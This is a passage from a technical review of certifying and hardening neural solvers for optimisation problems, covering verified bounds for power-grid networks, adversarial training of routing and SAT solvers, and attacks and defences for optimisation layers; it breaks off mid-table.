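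The currents in the voltage network are linear functions of the voltages, which CROWN handles directly. CROWN's fast version doesn't support the two other operations in these formulas, magnitudes and products, so Giraud and colleagues bound each above and below with simpler functions.

**Magnitudes.** A voltage or current with real part a and imaginary part b has magnitude √(a² + b²). If M is the larger of |a| and |b|, and m the smaller, then

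$$\max\Big\{M,\;\frac{M+m}{\sqrt2}\Big\}\;\le\;\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\;\le\;M+(\sqrt2-1)\,m.$$

Both bounds use only maxima, minima and absolute values, which ReLUs can represent. For a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the true magnitude is 1 and the bounds are 0.990 and 1.049. Each bound is off by at most about 8%.

**Products.** Power is a sum of products of voltages and currents. If x lies in [x^L, x^U] and y in [y^L, y^U], the *McCormick relaxation* encloses xy between linear functions:

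$$\begin{aligned}
xy&\ge x^L y+y^L x-x^L y^L, & xy&\ge x^U y+y^U x-x^U y^U,\\
xy&\le x^U y+y^L x-x^U y^L, & xy&\le x^L y+y^U x-x^L y^U.
\end{aligned}$$

The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. For example, if a voltage component lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a current component between −1 and 1, the true product at the midpoints, 1 and 0, is 0 but the upper bound is 0.1. Halving the width of both ranges reduces this error to 0.025.

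This explains the order in which the training of a voltage network introduces its penalties:

1. For the first 50 passes through the data, only the ordinary loss applies. It combines the prediction error with penalties for broken limits and for violating the physics at the training points.
2. From pass 50, the loss also includes the bounds on voltages and line currents. Reducing these narrows the ranges that enter the McCormick relaxation.
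3. From pass 300, it also includes the bounds on generator power, which depend on the products. The training recomputes the ranges every 50 passes, because they do not update automatically when the weights change.

Training lasts 1,000 passes. After 500, it sets half of the weights to zero. This step, called *pruning*, narrows the ranges of the neurons' inputs and makes the final verification easier. The comparison networks were pruned the same way, so pruning doesn't explain the difference between the networks.

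Splitting the domain can also tighten the bounds during training. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) does this for systems subject to random noise, training a network whose properties prove that a controller will probably reach its target and avoid unsafe states. The loss adds up bounds on the violations in every cell of a partition of the state space, and a loss of zero proves that the constraints hold everywhere. For a suitable network, this loss tends to zero as the cells shrink. Such a partition isn't practical for a large power grid, because halving the range of each of the 503 loads in the 793-bus grid would produce 2⁵⁰³ cells.

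### Certified and observed violations

Giraud and colleagues tested grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. They trained on 40,000 instances and tested on 5,000. The voltage networks had three layers of 100 to 250 neurons, much larger than the 2022 networks. The table gives their largest violations in per unit. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the bounds in the loss.

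| Grid | Active power, test data | Active power, certified | Voltage, test data | Voltage, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 / 0.30 | 68.89 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 3.44 / 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 / 1.48 | 70.98 / 2.32 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 1.32 / 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 / 3.70 | 171.85 / 17.20 | 0.13 / 0.08 | 2.73 / 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 / 0.76 | 3,820 / 4.66 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 53.0 / 0.35 |

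The certified bounds fell on every grid. On the 793-bus grid, the bound for active power fell by a factor of about 800, and the bound for reactive power fell from 3,559 to 6.72 pu. The certified line overload fell to zero on the 57-bus grid and by a factor of at least seven on the others.

In the test data, however, training with the bounds increased the voltage networks' maximum violation in nine of 16 cases, reduced it in five and left it at zero in two. The cases cover active power, reactive power, voltage and line flow on each of the four grids.

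These results are compatible because the bounds for the ordinary networks are extremely loose. On the usual base of 100 megawatts per unit, 3,820 pu is 382,000 megawatts, or 29 times the nominal load of the whole 793-bus grid. The verifier's time limit and relaxations loosen the bounds, and the electrical formulas can loosen them further. A line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu multiplies a voltage difference by 5,000, so an error of 0.01 pu in a voltage becomes an error of about 50 pu in a current, and an unnecessarily wide voltage range grows in the same way.

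Training can therefore reduce the bound without reducing any real violation. Suppose part of a network computes

$$y=10\operatorname{ReLU}(\theta)-10\operatorname{ReLU}(\theta),\qquad \theta\in[-1,1].$$

The two terms always cancel, so y is zero. But if a verifier relaxes the two ReLUs separately, its best linear upper bound on y is 5. Gradient descent on this bound can shrink both weights from 10 to 0, which lowers the bound from 5 to 0 and leaves every output unchanged. Splitting the domain at θ = 0 would also give the exact answer, but a large network has too many such splits for a verifier to check within a few minutes.

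The test data and certificates don't show how much of the improvement on the 793-bus grid is real. They put the true worst active-power violation between 0.75 and 3,820 pu for the ordinary network and between 0.76 and 4.66 pu for the new one. Because these ranges overlap, the true worst case could have fallen a great deal or even risen. The same is true of active power, reactive power and voltage on all four grids. Proving an improvement would require an input on which the ordinary network's violation exceeds the new network's certified bound. The binary search behind the certificates can find such inputs, but the published tables list only the upper limits.

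The 2022 results make a real improvement more plausible, because penalising the exact worst violation during training reduced it. Those networks had only 45 ReLUs, few enough for a MILP to compute that violation. It is still unknown whether penalising a loose bound works as well in a much larger network.

A tighter certificate is useful even if the network's behaviour hardly changed. The ordinary 57-bus voltage network didn't overload a line at any tested demand, so it may already have been free of overloads, but only the network trained with the bounds is proven to be. Training with the bounds also weakens the objection in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* that verification is too pessimistic. On the 793-bus grid, the certified active-power violation for the network trained with the bounds is about 6 times the largest violation in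 the test data, compared with about 5,000 times for the ordinary network.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the choice of domain, since the certificate covers every combination of loads while the test loads have a correlation of 0.75.

### Is the 793-bus network safe to use?

A voltage bound of 0.35 pu is too weak to serve as an operating guarantee. Grids normally keep voltages within about 5% to 10% of their nominal value of 1 pu, and this bound does not rule out a voltage going beyond its limit by another 35% of nominal. Giraud and colleagues say that the bound may need to come down further before widespread use. The true worst case may be much smaller, but the test data contain a violation of 0.05 pu, five times the largest violation for the ordinary network.

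They are less concerned about the remaining generator violations, because an operator can move a generator's setting back within its limits. But the other generators then have to supply the difference, which changes the voltages and line flows, so the certificates for those quantities no longer hold.

The predicted state also matches the requested demand less closely. On the 793-bus grid, the average match at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active load and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive load. The worst-case term doesn't bound this mismatch, so training can lower the certified violations by moving towards states that serve somewhat different loads. The ordinary loss discourages this only at the training points. On the 300-bus grid, however, the match improved slightly.

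Giraud and colleagues conclude that the network learns the feasible states more precisely from the bounds. The 793-bus results give little support for this, since the largest active-power violation in the test data barely changed, the largest voltage violation grew and the loads matched less well. The network's costs did move closer to the conventional solver's, and the score for this rose from 97.4% to 98.8%, but on the 300-bus grid the same score fell from 97.8% to 95.8%.

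Another weakness is that the loss averages the bounds within each type of limit, so it can fall when many small violations disappear even if the largest remains. On the 118-bus grid, the certified violation was under 0.5% of capacity for more than 70% of the generator limits but 10.8% for the worst generator. Penalising the largest bound would target that generator directly, though each update might then improve only one limit.

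The power networks have tighter bounds on generator voltages, at most 0.10 pu on every grid and zero on the 118-bus grid. Their certified active-power violation fell from 38.86 to 4.11 pu on the 793-bus grid, but by about 45% on the 57- and 300-bus grids, less than the 55% minimum that Giraud and colleagues give in their discussion. The training does not control the worst line flows, and on the 300-bus grid the largest line overload in the test data rose from 1.20 to 1.77 pu.

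The method's clearest advantage over the 2022 version is training speed. The 2022 version put a MILP in the loss, which made training at least 12 times slower, even for much smaller networks. Adding the bounds made the voltage networks take 1.12 to 1.42 times as long to train, with the largest increase on the 793-bus grid, from 19.9 to 28.3 hours. The power networks took about as long to train with the bounds as without them.

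### Building an easy bound into the network

Giraud and colleagues use standard networks and train them to be easier to verify. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, instead change the network's structure so that one useful bound is always easy to compute. An SMLE network has the form

$$\hat x(\theta)=W\bar z+c,\qquad \bar z=\max\big\{l(\theta),\,\min\{u(\theta),\,h(\theta)\}\big\}.$$

Here h is the main network, which can be as complicated as the user likes. The functions l and u are simple and trainable, such as constants or linear functions. They clip each output of h to a range before the final linear layer. The clipped output z̄ always stays between l(θ) and u(θ), so a verifier can ignore h and check every z̄ in that range.

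Suppose the final layer computes 2z̄ − 1 and clipping keeps z̄ between 0.2 and 0.9, so the output lies between −0.6 and 0.8. If the output cannot exceed 0.7, the network fails the check at z̄ = 0.9. The smallest correction, measured by the squared change in the layer's two parameters, replaces 2z̄ − 1 with about 1.95z̄ − 1.055. The main network needs no retraining for the guarantee to hold.

The training method automates this correction:

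1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the prediction error.
2. Search for a *counterexample*, a permitted input and a z̄ within its clipping range that together break the required property.
3. Make the smallest change to the final layer that satisfies the property at the stored counterexamples.
4. After ordinary training ends, repeat steps 2 and 3 until no counterexample remains or the procedure reaches its iteration limit.

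If the search finds no counterexample, the property holds for every permitted input. If the procedure reaches its limit first, there is no guarantee. A counterexample doesn't prove that the network is unsafe, because h may never produce that value of z̄. The method is therefore conservative and may lose some accuracy by altering a network that was already safe.

Francobaldi and Lombardi haven't proved that the corrections always finish, but the corrections finished for every network they tested. The tests covered artificial regression problems, time-series forecasts whose successive values must not jump too far, and classification with labels that must not occur together. SMLE's accuracy was usually close to that of the alternatives. A network trained on corrected data, but without any guarantee, broke the hardest regression properties on more than half of the test cases. Correcting each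 answer after prediction guaranteed the property, but on the hardest classification tasks it made inference about 8,000 times slower than plain prediction, while SMLE roughly doubled the time.

Giraud and colleagues always obtain a bound, though it may be too large to be useful. SMLE guarantees that the stated property is fully satisfied, but only if its corrections finish. This guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, since Francobaldi and Lombardi leave floating-point errors to future work. SMLE's check doesn't become harder as the main network grows, whereas CROWN's relaxations can loosen with every layer.

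None of their tests involved a learned solver, and the properties they consider don't fit most optimisation problems well. Each property has the form "if the input is in this region, the output must be in that region". Fixed generator limits fit this form, but a line limit depends on both demand and generation. In the small example, the requirement x ≥ θ² likewise changes with θ. A user could require x ≥ ¼ for θ up to ½ and x ≥ 1 above that, but the average answer would then be at least 0.625, compared with an optimum of 0.333. Ten equal intervals would lower this to 0.385. With many inputs, the number of regions quickly becomes unmanageable.

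DC-OPF may have a simpler solution. The line limits are linear in demand and generation, so with linear clipping functions, checking the limits over all permitted demands and values of z̄ would still be a linear program. Francobaldi and Lombardi don't develop this case. The AC equations contain products of voltages, so they would again require the relaxations that SMLE avoids.

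## Adversarial training of combinatorial solvers

The certified bounds used for power grids have no counterpart yet in routing, where a network builds its answer from a series of discrete choices. Zhou and colleagues leave such certificates to future work. Researchers who want a more robust routing or satisfiability solver therefore train it on attacked instances and then test it.

### Where attacked instances enter the training

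A routing network that builds its tour stop by stop gives each tour π a probability, the product of the probabilities of its choices:

$$p_w(\pi\mid\theta)=\prod_s p_w(\pi_s\mid\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{s-1},\theta).$$

Training minimises the expected tour length. The usual method, a reinforcement-learning rule called REINFORCE, estimates the gradient from sampled tours:

$$\nabla_w\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(\pi,\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p_w}\Big[\big(C(\pi,\theta)-b(\theta)\big)\,\nabla_w\log p_w(\pi\mid\theta)\Big].$$

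The baseline b(θ) is a typical tour length for the same instance, such as the length of the tour that the best network so far builds. If the baseline is 11 and the network samples tours of length 10 and 12, a training step makes the first tour more likely and the second less likely. Each instance has its own baseline, so an instance whose tours are all long doesn't dominate the update.

Adversarial training leaves this rule alone and changes the instances. In its plain form, each round has three steps:

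1. Draw a batch of ordinary instances.
2. Hold the weights fixed and move the stops by gradient ascent, so that the network's tours get worse.
3. Hold the stops fixed and update the weights with the REINFORCE gradient on the altered instances.

The formula does not include the optimal tour, so there is no need to solve the altered instances. NeuroSAT, by contrast, is trained on correct yes-or-no answers, so its training needs attacks that leave the correct answer known.

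### Fine-tuning a satisfiability solver

Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT without attacks for 60 passes through formulas of 10 to 40 variables, then for another 10 passes with 5% of the formulas attacked. Severe changes harmed the network, so they let the attack alter only 1% of the literals in satisfiable formulas, instead of the 5% used to test the network's weaknesses. For comparison, they trained another network on 10% more data without attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SATLIB and UNI3SAT are external benchmark collections.

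| Test formulas | Ordinary training | 10% more data | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| SATLIB | 66.1 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| UNI3SAT | 86.0 | 85.1 | 86.9 |

Training on attacked formulas helped more than training on extra ordinary ones in almost every test, including tests on formulas much larger than those used in training. The comparison slightly favours the attacked formulas, because the network trained on them got ten further passes, which is 17% more training, while the other network got 10% more. SATLIB is the exception, but results there varied so much between training runs that the drop may be due to chance.

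The gain under attack is small in absolute terms. The fine-tuned NeuroSAT scored 54% on attacked formulas of the size it was trained on and 44% on larger ones. Half the generated formulas are satisfiable, so a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" would score 50%, even under an attack, as long as the attack leaves the correct answers unchanged.

Geisler and colleagues conclude that strong changes can still fool the network, and they suspect that it isn't expressive enough. The fine-tuning was also light, so a longer run might have achieved more. But training on stronger changes made NeuroSAT worse, which fits their explanation.

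### Giving hard instances more weight

Zhang and colleagues mix ordinary and attacked instances and let the harder ones count for more. Their hardness measure H compares the network's tours with those of a slightly better copy. Within a batch, instance i gets the weight

$$\omega_i=\frac{\exp\big(F(H_i)/T\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(F(H_j)/T\big)},$$

where F is a fixed transformation and T is a "temperature" that controls how unequal the weights are. When Zhou and colleagues reproduced the method, they used the hyperbolic tangent for F and lowered T steadily from 20. Suppose a batch has two instances, one of hardness 0 and one of hardness 0.5. At T = 20 the harder instance gets 51% of the weight, at T = 1 it gets 61%, and at T = 0.2 it gets 91%. Training thus begins with nearly equal weights and gradually concentrates on the current failures. (The pseudocode in the 2022 paper raises the temperature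 instead, which contradicts its own explanation.)

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50-stop instances with three to seven clusters, a layout that never appeared in training. Over 15 runs, training on attacked instances significantly reduced the optimality gap. The weights mainly made training faster and the results more consistent.

Li and colleagues later tested the method on 10,000 sets of 50 stops drawn from real-world instances. They compared it with ordinary training and with their own method, COGS, which changes where the attack starts. COGS trains a generative network on clustered layouts and samples new layouts from it, including mixtures of tight clusters and scattered stops. It then applies Zhang and colleagues' attack and weights to these samples. All three methods start from a network trained on uniform instances.

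| Further training | Average gap (%) | Average gap on the worst 0.5% of instances (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform instances | 2.50 | 33.2 |
| Hardness-weighted, from uniform instances | 1.82 | 13.4 |
| COGS | 1.83 | 9.9 |

Hardness-weighted training cut the gap on the worst cases by more than half, even though the attacked instances remain close to uniform. COGS reduced that gap further without changing the average. On artificial clustered instances, the average gap fell from 9.1% to 5.7% and the gap on the worst 1% fell from 220% to 70%, which is still a tour 1.7 times as long as the optimum.

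Most of this further gain came from the broader layouts. When Li and colleagues removed the attack from COGS, the gap barely changed on the worst 0.5%, at 10.1%, and fell from 13.7% to 12.2% on the worst 0.1%. Removing the generative network and training directly on the clustered layouts, with the attack still in place, raised the two gaps to 11.1% and 16.3%. If a user can describe the layouts a solver will be used on, training on a wide sample of them may help more than attacking uniform ones.

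### Three networks that share the work

Zhou and colleagues found that plain adversarial training protected a routing network at the expense of ordinary instances. Their remedy, the Collaborative Neural Framework, trains several networks together. The main experiments use POMO, a routing network with about a million parameters, and start from three copies of a version trained on uniform instances. Each training step works as follows:

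1. Draw a batch of 64 ordinary instances.
2. Attack each copy separately, which gives three altered versions of every instance.
3. Make one more altered version with a *global attack*. At every step of this attack, find the copy with the shortest tour on the current version and move the stops to make that copy do worse.
4. Pool the ordinary and altered instances, 320 in all, and record the length of each copy's tour on each of them.
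5. Feed the instances and tour lengths to a small network, the *router*, which scores every pairing of an instance with a copy. Each copy trains on the 64 instances with the highest scores for it.
6. Run the copies again. Reward the router for every instance on which the best of the three tours has become shorter.

The router can send an instance to several copies or to none, but each copy gets the same amount of training. The copies start out identical and become different because they sample different tours and so produce different attacks. After training, the user discards the router, runs all three copies on each new instance and keeps the shortest tour.

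The global attack is meant to find instances that none of the three copies solves well. But in the main experiments, each attack took only one gradient step, to save time. The attack therefore selects a copy only once, using the unaltered instance, and works much like a separate attack on that copy. With two or more steps, as in one of the ablation experiments, it can switch between copies.

The table gives the average optimality gap, in per cent, on 1,000 test instances. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary instances and the second is for instances produced by attacking the trained networks themselves. In capacitated vehicle routing (CVRP), vehicles of limited capacity deliver to customers with different demands, and the attack changes both the demands and the locations.

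| Training | Networks | TSP, 100 stops | TSP, 200 stops | CVRP, 100 customers | CVRP, 200 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.144 / 35.8 | 0.736 / 63.5 | 1.209 / 3.98 | 2.122 / 16.2 |
| Plain adversarial | 1 | 0.365 / 0.330 | 2.151 / 1.154 | 1.456 / 0.935 | 3.249 / 1.435 |
| Plain adversarial | 3 | 0.255 / 0.243 | 1.884 / 1.011 | 1.256 / 0.809 | 2.919 / 1.296 |
| Hardness-weighted | 3 | 0.135 / 0.316 | 0.683 / 1.273 | 1.085 / 0.848 | 1.974 / 1.367 |
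| Collaborative framework | 3 | 0.118 / 0.217 | 0.614 / 0.952 | 1.073 / 0.769 | 2.031 / 1.198 |

Every form of adversarial training removed nearly all of the damage. The framework had the lowest gap under attack on all four problems. On ordinary instances it was the best in the table on three, and hardness-weighted training was slightly better on the fourth, 200-customer CVRP.

Plain adversarial training left the single network better at attacked instances than at uniform ones. With 200 stops, its gap was 1.2% on attacked instances and 2.2% on uniform ones. The network trains only on attacked instances, so the uniform instances it started from now differ from its training data.

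### What three networks contribute

Running three networks and keeping the best tour lowers the gap however the networks were trained. With 100 stops, going from one adversarially trained network to three reduced the gap under attack from 0.330% to 0.243%, and the framework reduced it to 0.217%, so about three-quarters of the total reduction comes from having three networks. On ordinary instances, three networks reduced the gap from 0.365% to 0.255% and the framework reduced it to 0.118%, so having three networks accounts for less than half of the reduction.

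Most of the remaining fall doesn't depend on the router or the global attack. Three hardness-weighted networks, which also train on both ordinary and attacked instances, reached a gap of 0.135%. The framework's main advantage over them is under attack, where its gap is 0.217% and theirs is 0.316%.

The framework's gap on ordinary instances is 0.118%, compared with 0.144% for the original network, but it takes three times as much computation on one processor. The table doesn't include three ordinarily trained networks, which might have done as well. TRS, an ensemble method that Zhou and colleagues adapted from image classification, reached 0.098% on ordinary instances, but its gap on attacked instances was 0.528%.

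They tested two other explanations, extra training time and extra parameters, and neither alone explains the result. The framework took 85 hours to train on 100-stop instances, compared with 32 for three networks given plain adversarial training. Giving plain adversarial training about the same time lowered its gap only to 0.246% on ordinary instances and 0.278% on instances that fooled the original network, compared with 0.118% and 0.236% for the framework. A single network with 3.6 million parameters also did worse than three small ones, with gaps of 0.335% and 0.406% after adversarial training.

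Removing the router did more harm than removing the global attack. Replacing the router with a simple rule, under which each copy trains on the instances it solves worst, raised the gap on ordinary 100-stop instances from 0.118% to 0.187%. With the router, one copy specialised in ordinary instances and another in attacked ones. Running only one copy to save time would therefore lose much of the benefit.

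### Were the attacks new to the networks?

Zhou and colleagues trained and tested the POMO networks with the same attack, an extended version of the one by Zhang and colleagues. They generated some test instances by attacking the original network and others by attacking the trained ones. In a second experiment, they used ROCO, the attack by Lu and colleagues that shortens individual legs, to both train and test a different network for the asymmetric travelling salesman problem. They did not train any network against one of these attacks and test it against the other.

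The ROCO experiment was also an easy test of a defence, because the attack raised the original network's gap only from 0.78% to 0.93%. Three networks given plain adversarial training reduced the gaps on ordinary and attacked instances to 0.30% and 0.32%, and the framework reduced them to 0.25% and 0.28%, so almost all of the gain came from having three networks.

The reported figures may understate the worst case, even for the familiar attack. To test a method with three networks, Zhou and colleagues attack each network, pool the 3,000 resulting instances, draw 1,000 of them, and score the best of the three tours for each. An instance that worsens one network's tour may not worsen another's. The global attack, run for many steps, would be a harder test because it targets whichever network is currently best.

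They left out the attack by Geisler and colleagues that inserts new stops. It applies only to networks trained on known optimal tours, and it relies on properties of the travelling salesman problem that are hard to extend to other routing problems. Both are good reasons not to train against it. But the altered instances are ordinary sets of stops, so anyone could generate them with a suitable network and give them to the defended networks.

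### Unfamiliar layouts and sizes

Tests on instances that were not generated by an attack are a better guide to practical value. Zhou and colleagues tested the networks trained on 100 stops on two new layouts. "Rotation" rotates a subset of the stops around a corner of the map, and "explosion" pushes stops away from a random point, leaving a hole. The table shows average gaps in per cent.

| Test instances | Ordinary, 1 network | Plain adversarial, 3 | Hardness-weighted, 3 | Collaborative framework, 3 |
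|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 100 stops | 0.471 | 0.508 | 0.204 | 0.193 |
| Explosion, 100 stops | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.107 | 0.084 |
| Uniform, 200 stops | 1.658 | 2.362 | 1.414 | 1.383 |
| Rotation, 200 stops | 2.936 | 3.176 | 2.184 | 2.055 |

Plain adversarial training made the results worse in every case, even with three networks. Robustness to an attack therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to other changes. The two methods that also train on ordinary instances did much better, with little difference between them. Hardness weighting already gives most of the improvement that Zhou and colleagues report for their framework.

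On 39 real-world instances from TSPLib, with 100 to 1,002 stops, the framework beat the original network on 30, tied on one and lost on eight. Some of the improvements were large. On one instance with 493 stops, the original network's tour was 83% longer than optimal and the framework's was 9% longer. On another, with 417 stops, the framework did worse, with a tour 21% longer than optimal compared with the original network's 18%.

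### Several objectives at once

Many routing problems have more than one cost, such as time and fuel. A solution is *Pareto-optimal* if no other is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one. A user usually wants a spread of such solutions, called the Pareto front. Some networks take preference weights λ along with the instance and return a solution suited to those weights, so running the network with many weights approximates the front. Researchers measure the quality of the approximation by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of cost combinations that the solutions improve on, up to a fixed reference point.

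*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (January 2026) extends attack and defence to these networks. The attack fixes one set of preference weights and changes the instance through three steps of gradient ascent on the reinforcement-learning loss for those weights. After the attack on knapsack problems with 100 items and two objectives, one network's hypervolume was 7.1% below that of an exact method applied to weighted sums of the objectives.

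The defence continues the training of an existing network:

1. Attack the original network under 101 sets of preference weights for two objectives, or 105 for three, with 100 instances each. Keep the resulting pool of about 10,000 instances for the whole of training.
2. In each of 200 passes, draw 10,000 new uniform instances and form batches with equal shares from the new instances and the pool.
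3. For each batch, choose some preference weights and generate several slightly altered versions of them.
4. Run the current network with each version and select the one that gives the largest value of max λₖ|fₖ − zₖ\*|, where fₖ is the k-th cost and zₖ\* an ideal value for it.
5. Update the network using the selected weights.

Step 4 is meant to find preferences that the network handles badly. The largest value is an imperfect sign of poor performance, because even a perfect solver would get larger values for some preferences than for others. Dividing each value by a good reference solver's result for the same preference would correct for this, but would require more computation.

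The researchers defended four networks and tested them on clustered instances, which the training did not include. The table gives the range of hypervolume gaps across the four networks, in per cent, relative to a conventional method that optimises weighted sums of the objectives. A negative gap means that the network's front has a larger hypervolume than the conventional method's.

| Problem, 100 stops or items | Before the defence | After the defence |
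|---|---|---|
| Two-objective TSP | 0.72 to 1.40 | −0.14 to 0.57 |
| Two-objective CVRP | 0.93 to 2.75 | −2.23 to −0.31 |
| Two-objective knapsack | 1.35 to 1.91 | 0.46 to 1.04 |
| Three-objective TSP | 2.04 to 3.07 | 0.36 to 0.96 |

Every network improved on every problem. Two also improved on larger instances of the two-objective TSP, though one benefited less as the instances grew. Its gap on uniform instances fell from 1.69% to 0.81% with 150 stops, but only from 2.29% to 2.17% with 200.

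These results are evidence of better performance on unfamiliar layouts, but they provide little evidence of robustness to attack because the researchers didn't attack the defended networks again. The pool reflects the original network's weaknesses, and training can remove those while creating others. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by generating new attacks at every step. *DCL-GPGLS* (2026), a method that evolves rules for guiding a conventional routing search, likewise remeasures each instance's difficulty after every generation. The defence tested here adapts only its choice of preference weights as the network changes. Repeating the original attack on the defended networks would show whether that is enough.

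The experiments also lack a control network trained for the same 200 further passes on ordinary instances alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the attacked instances and how much from longer training. Geisler and colleagues included a control of this kind for NeuroSAT and found that extra ordinary data made almost no difference.

### Comparison with simple heuristics

A low gap on 100-stop instances doesn't guarantee that a network is worth using on larger ones. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested published routing networks on 228 TSP and 110 CVRP benchmark instances of up to 100,000 stops. The networks had trained on uniformly scattered stops. For each method, the survey reported the best result from all available trained versions.

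Many of the networks did worse than very simple rules. *Random insertion* takes the stops in random order and puts each one where it lengthens the tour least. Its TSP tours were on average 10.6% too long below 1,000 stops and 15.3% too long between 1,000 and 10,000. Tours from BQ, a network that builds them stop by stop, were 5.0% too long on the smaller instances and 19.0% too long on the larger ones, and BQ produced no usable answer for 17 of the 109 larger instances. On CVRP instances with under 1,000 customers, routes from a network called SIL were 40% too long, compared with 21% for always driving to the nearest customer.

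None of the networks in this comparison had adversarial training, but the TSPLib results give a rough idea of how much it would help. Seven of Zhou and colleagues' 39 instances have more than 500 stops. On these, the average gap was 21.1% for the original network and 18.4% for both the framework and the hardness-weighted networks. Random insertion's average gaps in the survey are below 18.4%, although the sets of instances differ.

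The attacks used in routing mostly rearrange a fixed number of stops, so they can't reveal failures that appear only when the number grows. Li and colleagues tested a hardness-trained network on TSPLib instances of up to 1,400 stops and found a correlation of 0.907 between its gap and the number of stops. Changes to the network itself have handled large instances better. L2R, which was trained only on uniform instances, uses the distances between stops and considers only a reduced set of candidates for the next stop. It solved every instance, with average gaps of 5.9% below 1,000 stops, 9.2% up to 10,000 and 8.5% beyond that. Ba and colleagues ran LKH-3 on the same TSP instances, and its average gap never exceeded 0.1%, but it took hours on the largest ones, while L2R took minutes.

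## Solvers that iterate or contain an optimisation step

Optimisation layers and unrolled solvers keep part of a conventional solver inside the network, so they can fail in ways that an ordinary network can't. An optimisation layer may return no answer, and the iterations of an unrolled solver may move away from the optimum.

### Making an optimisation layer fail

Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, attacked networks whose last layer solves

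$$\min_x\; x^\top Qx+p^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax=b,\quad Gx\le h,$$

where the earlier layers compute A and b from the input. To solve this problem, the layer has to solve a system of linear equations that contains A. If a row of A is zero or a combination of the other rows, A is *singular* and the system has no unique solution. The computer may then divide by zero and return "not a number" (NaN) instead of a decision. Rounding errors can cause the same failure when A is merely close to singular.

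The *singular values* of A are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The smallest, σ_min, equals the distance from A to the nearest singular matrix. The *condition number* κ = σ_max/σ_min, where σ_max is the largest singular value, is therefore large when A is close to singular relative to its size.

The attacker knows the network's weights and can submit any valid input, such as an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Wong and colleagues used gradient descent on the input in three ways:

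- *Zero row.* Set the first row of the current A to zero, and search for an input that produces this matrix. (If A has more rows than columns, use a column.)
- *Zero singular value.* Set the smallest singular value to zero, rebuild the matrix, and search for an input that produces it.
- *Condition number.* Increase the logarithm of κ directly.

The attacks were tested on three tasks. One network assigns random inputs to 50 bins. Another solves 4×4 jigsaw Sudoku puzzles, whose regions change from puzzle to puzzle, from a picture. The third chooses a car's acceleration and target speed from the car's state and an image of a traffic sign, and the attacker could alter only the image. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced a NaN.

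| Task | Zero row | Zero singular value | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, A of size 40×50 | 100 | 0.7 | 85.3 |
| Bins, A of size 50×50 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100 | 6.7 | 53.3 |
| Speed planning | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The third attack, which zeroes a singular value, often stalled at a condition number that was high but not high enough to cause a failure. It should be the easiest attack because it aims for the nearest singular matrix, but rebuilding the matrix involves multiplications whose rounding errors make the target slightly non-singular. A matrix with a row of zeros avoids this problem because it is singular regardless of rounding.

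The attack works only if the constraint matrix A depends on the input. Ordinary Sudoku has the same constraints in every puzzle, which is why Wong and colleagues used the jigsaw version. A projection layer for a power grid with fixed equations should also be safe from this attack, but one whose matrix changes with the grid's layout might not be.

### Capping the condition number

The defence puts an upper limit B on the condition number. It computes the singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, replaces every σᵢ with max{σᵢ, σ_max/B}, and multiplies the factors back together. (The published pseudocode has a minimum instead of a maximum, which contradicts the text and would leave a zero singular value at zero.) For example, take

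$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.99\\0.99&1.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 2 and 0.02, so κ is 100, and the equations Ax = b have the solution (−4.45, 5.55). With B = 10, the defence raises the smaller singular value to 0.2, which gives

$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.9\\0.9&1.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x'=\begin{pmatrix}0.05\\1.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new answer x′ satisfies A′x′ = b but misses each original constraint by 0.09. Under the original A, the left-hand sides are 1.09 and 1.11 instead of 1 and 1.2.

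A matrix of four ones has singular values 2 and 0, and the defence turns it into the same A′. The original equations have no solution, because they require x₁ + x₂ to equal both 1 and 1.2, but the layer still returns x′ = (0.05, 1.05). The defence has replaced an easily detected NaN with an answer that looks normal. A user can detect the problem by checking x′ against the original A and b.

Wong and colleagues also prove a bound on the change in the answer:

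$$\frac{\|x^*-x'\|}{\|x'\|}\le\frac{\kappa}{B},$$

where x\* is a solution of the original equations. In the example, the bound is 10 and the actual ratio is 6.1. They suggest passing the bound to whatever system uses the answer. If an attack makes A exactly singular, the bound is infinite, so it can serve as a warning but not as an estimate of the error.

No attack produced a NaN against the defence when B was 2, 10, 100 or 200. This only rules out missing answers, and the defended networks may still have given wrong ones. The next table shows their performance on ordinary inputs (lower losses are better).

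| Task | No defence | B = 2 | B = 10 | B = 100 | B = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, 40×50 (loss) | 24.99 | 9.14 | 11.67 | 23.36 | 23.27 |
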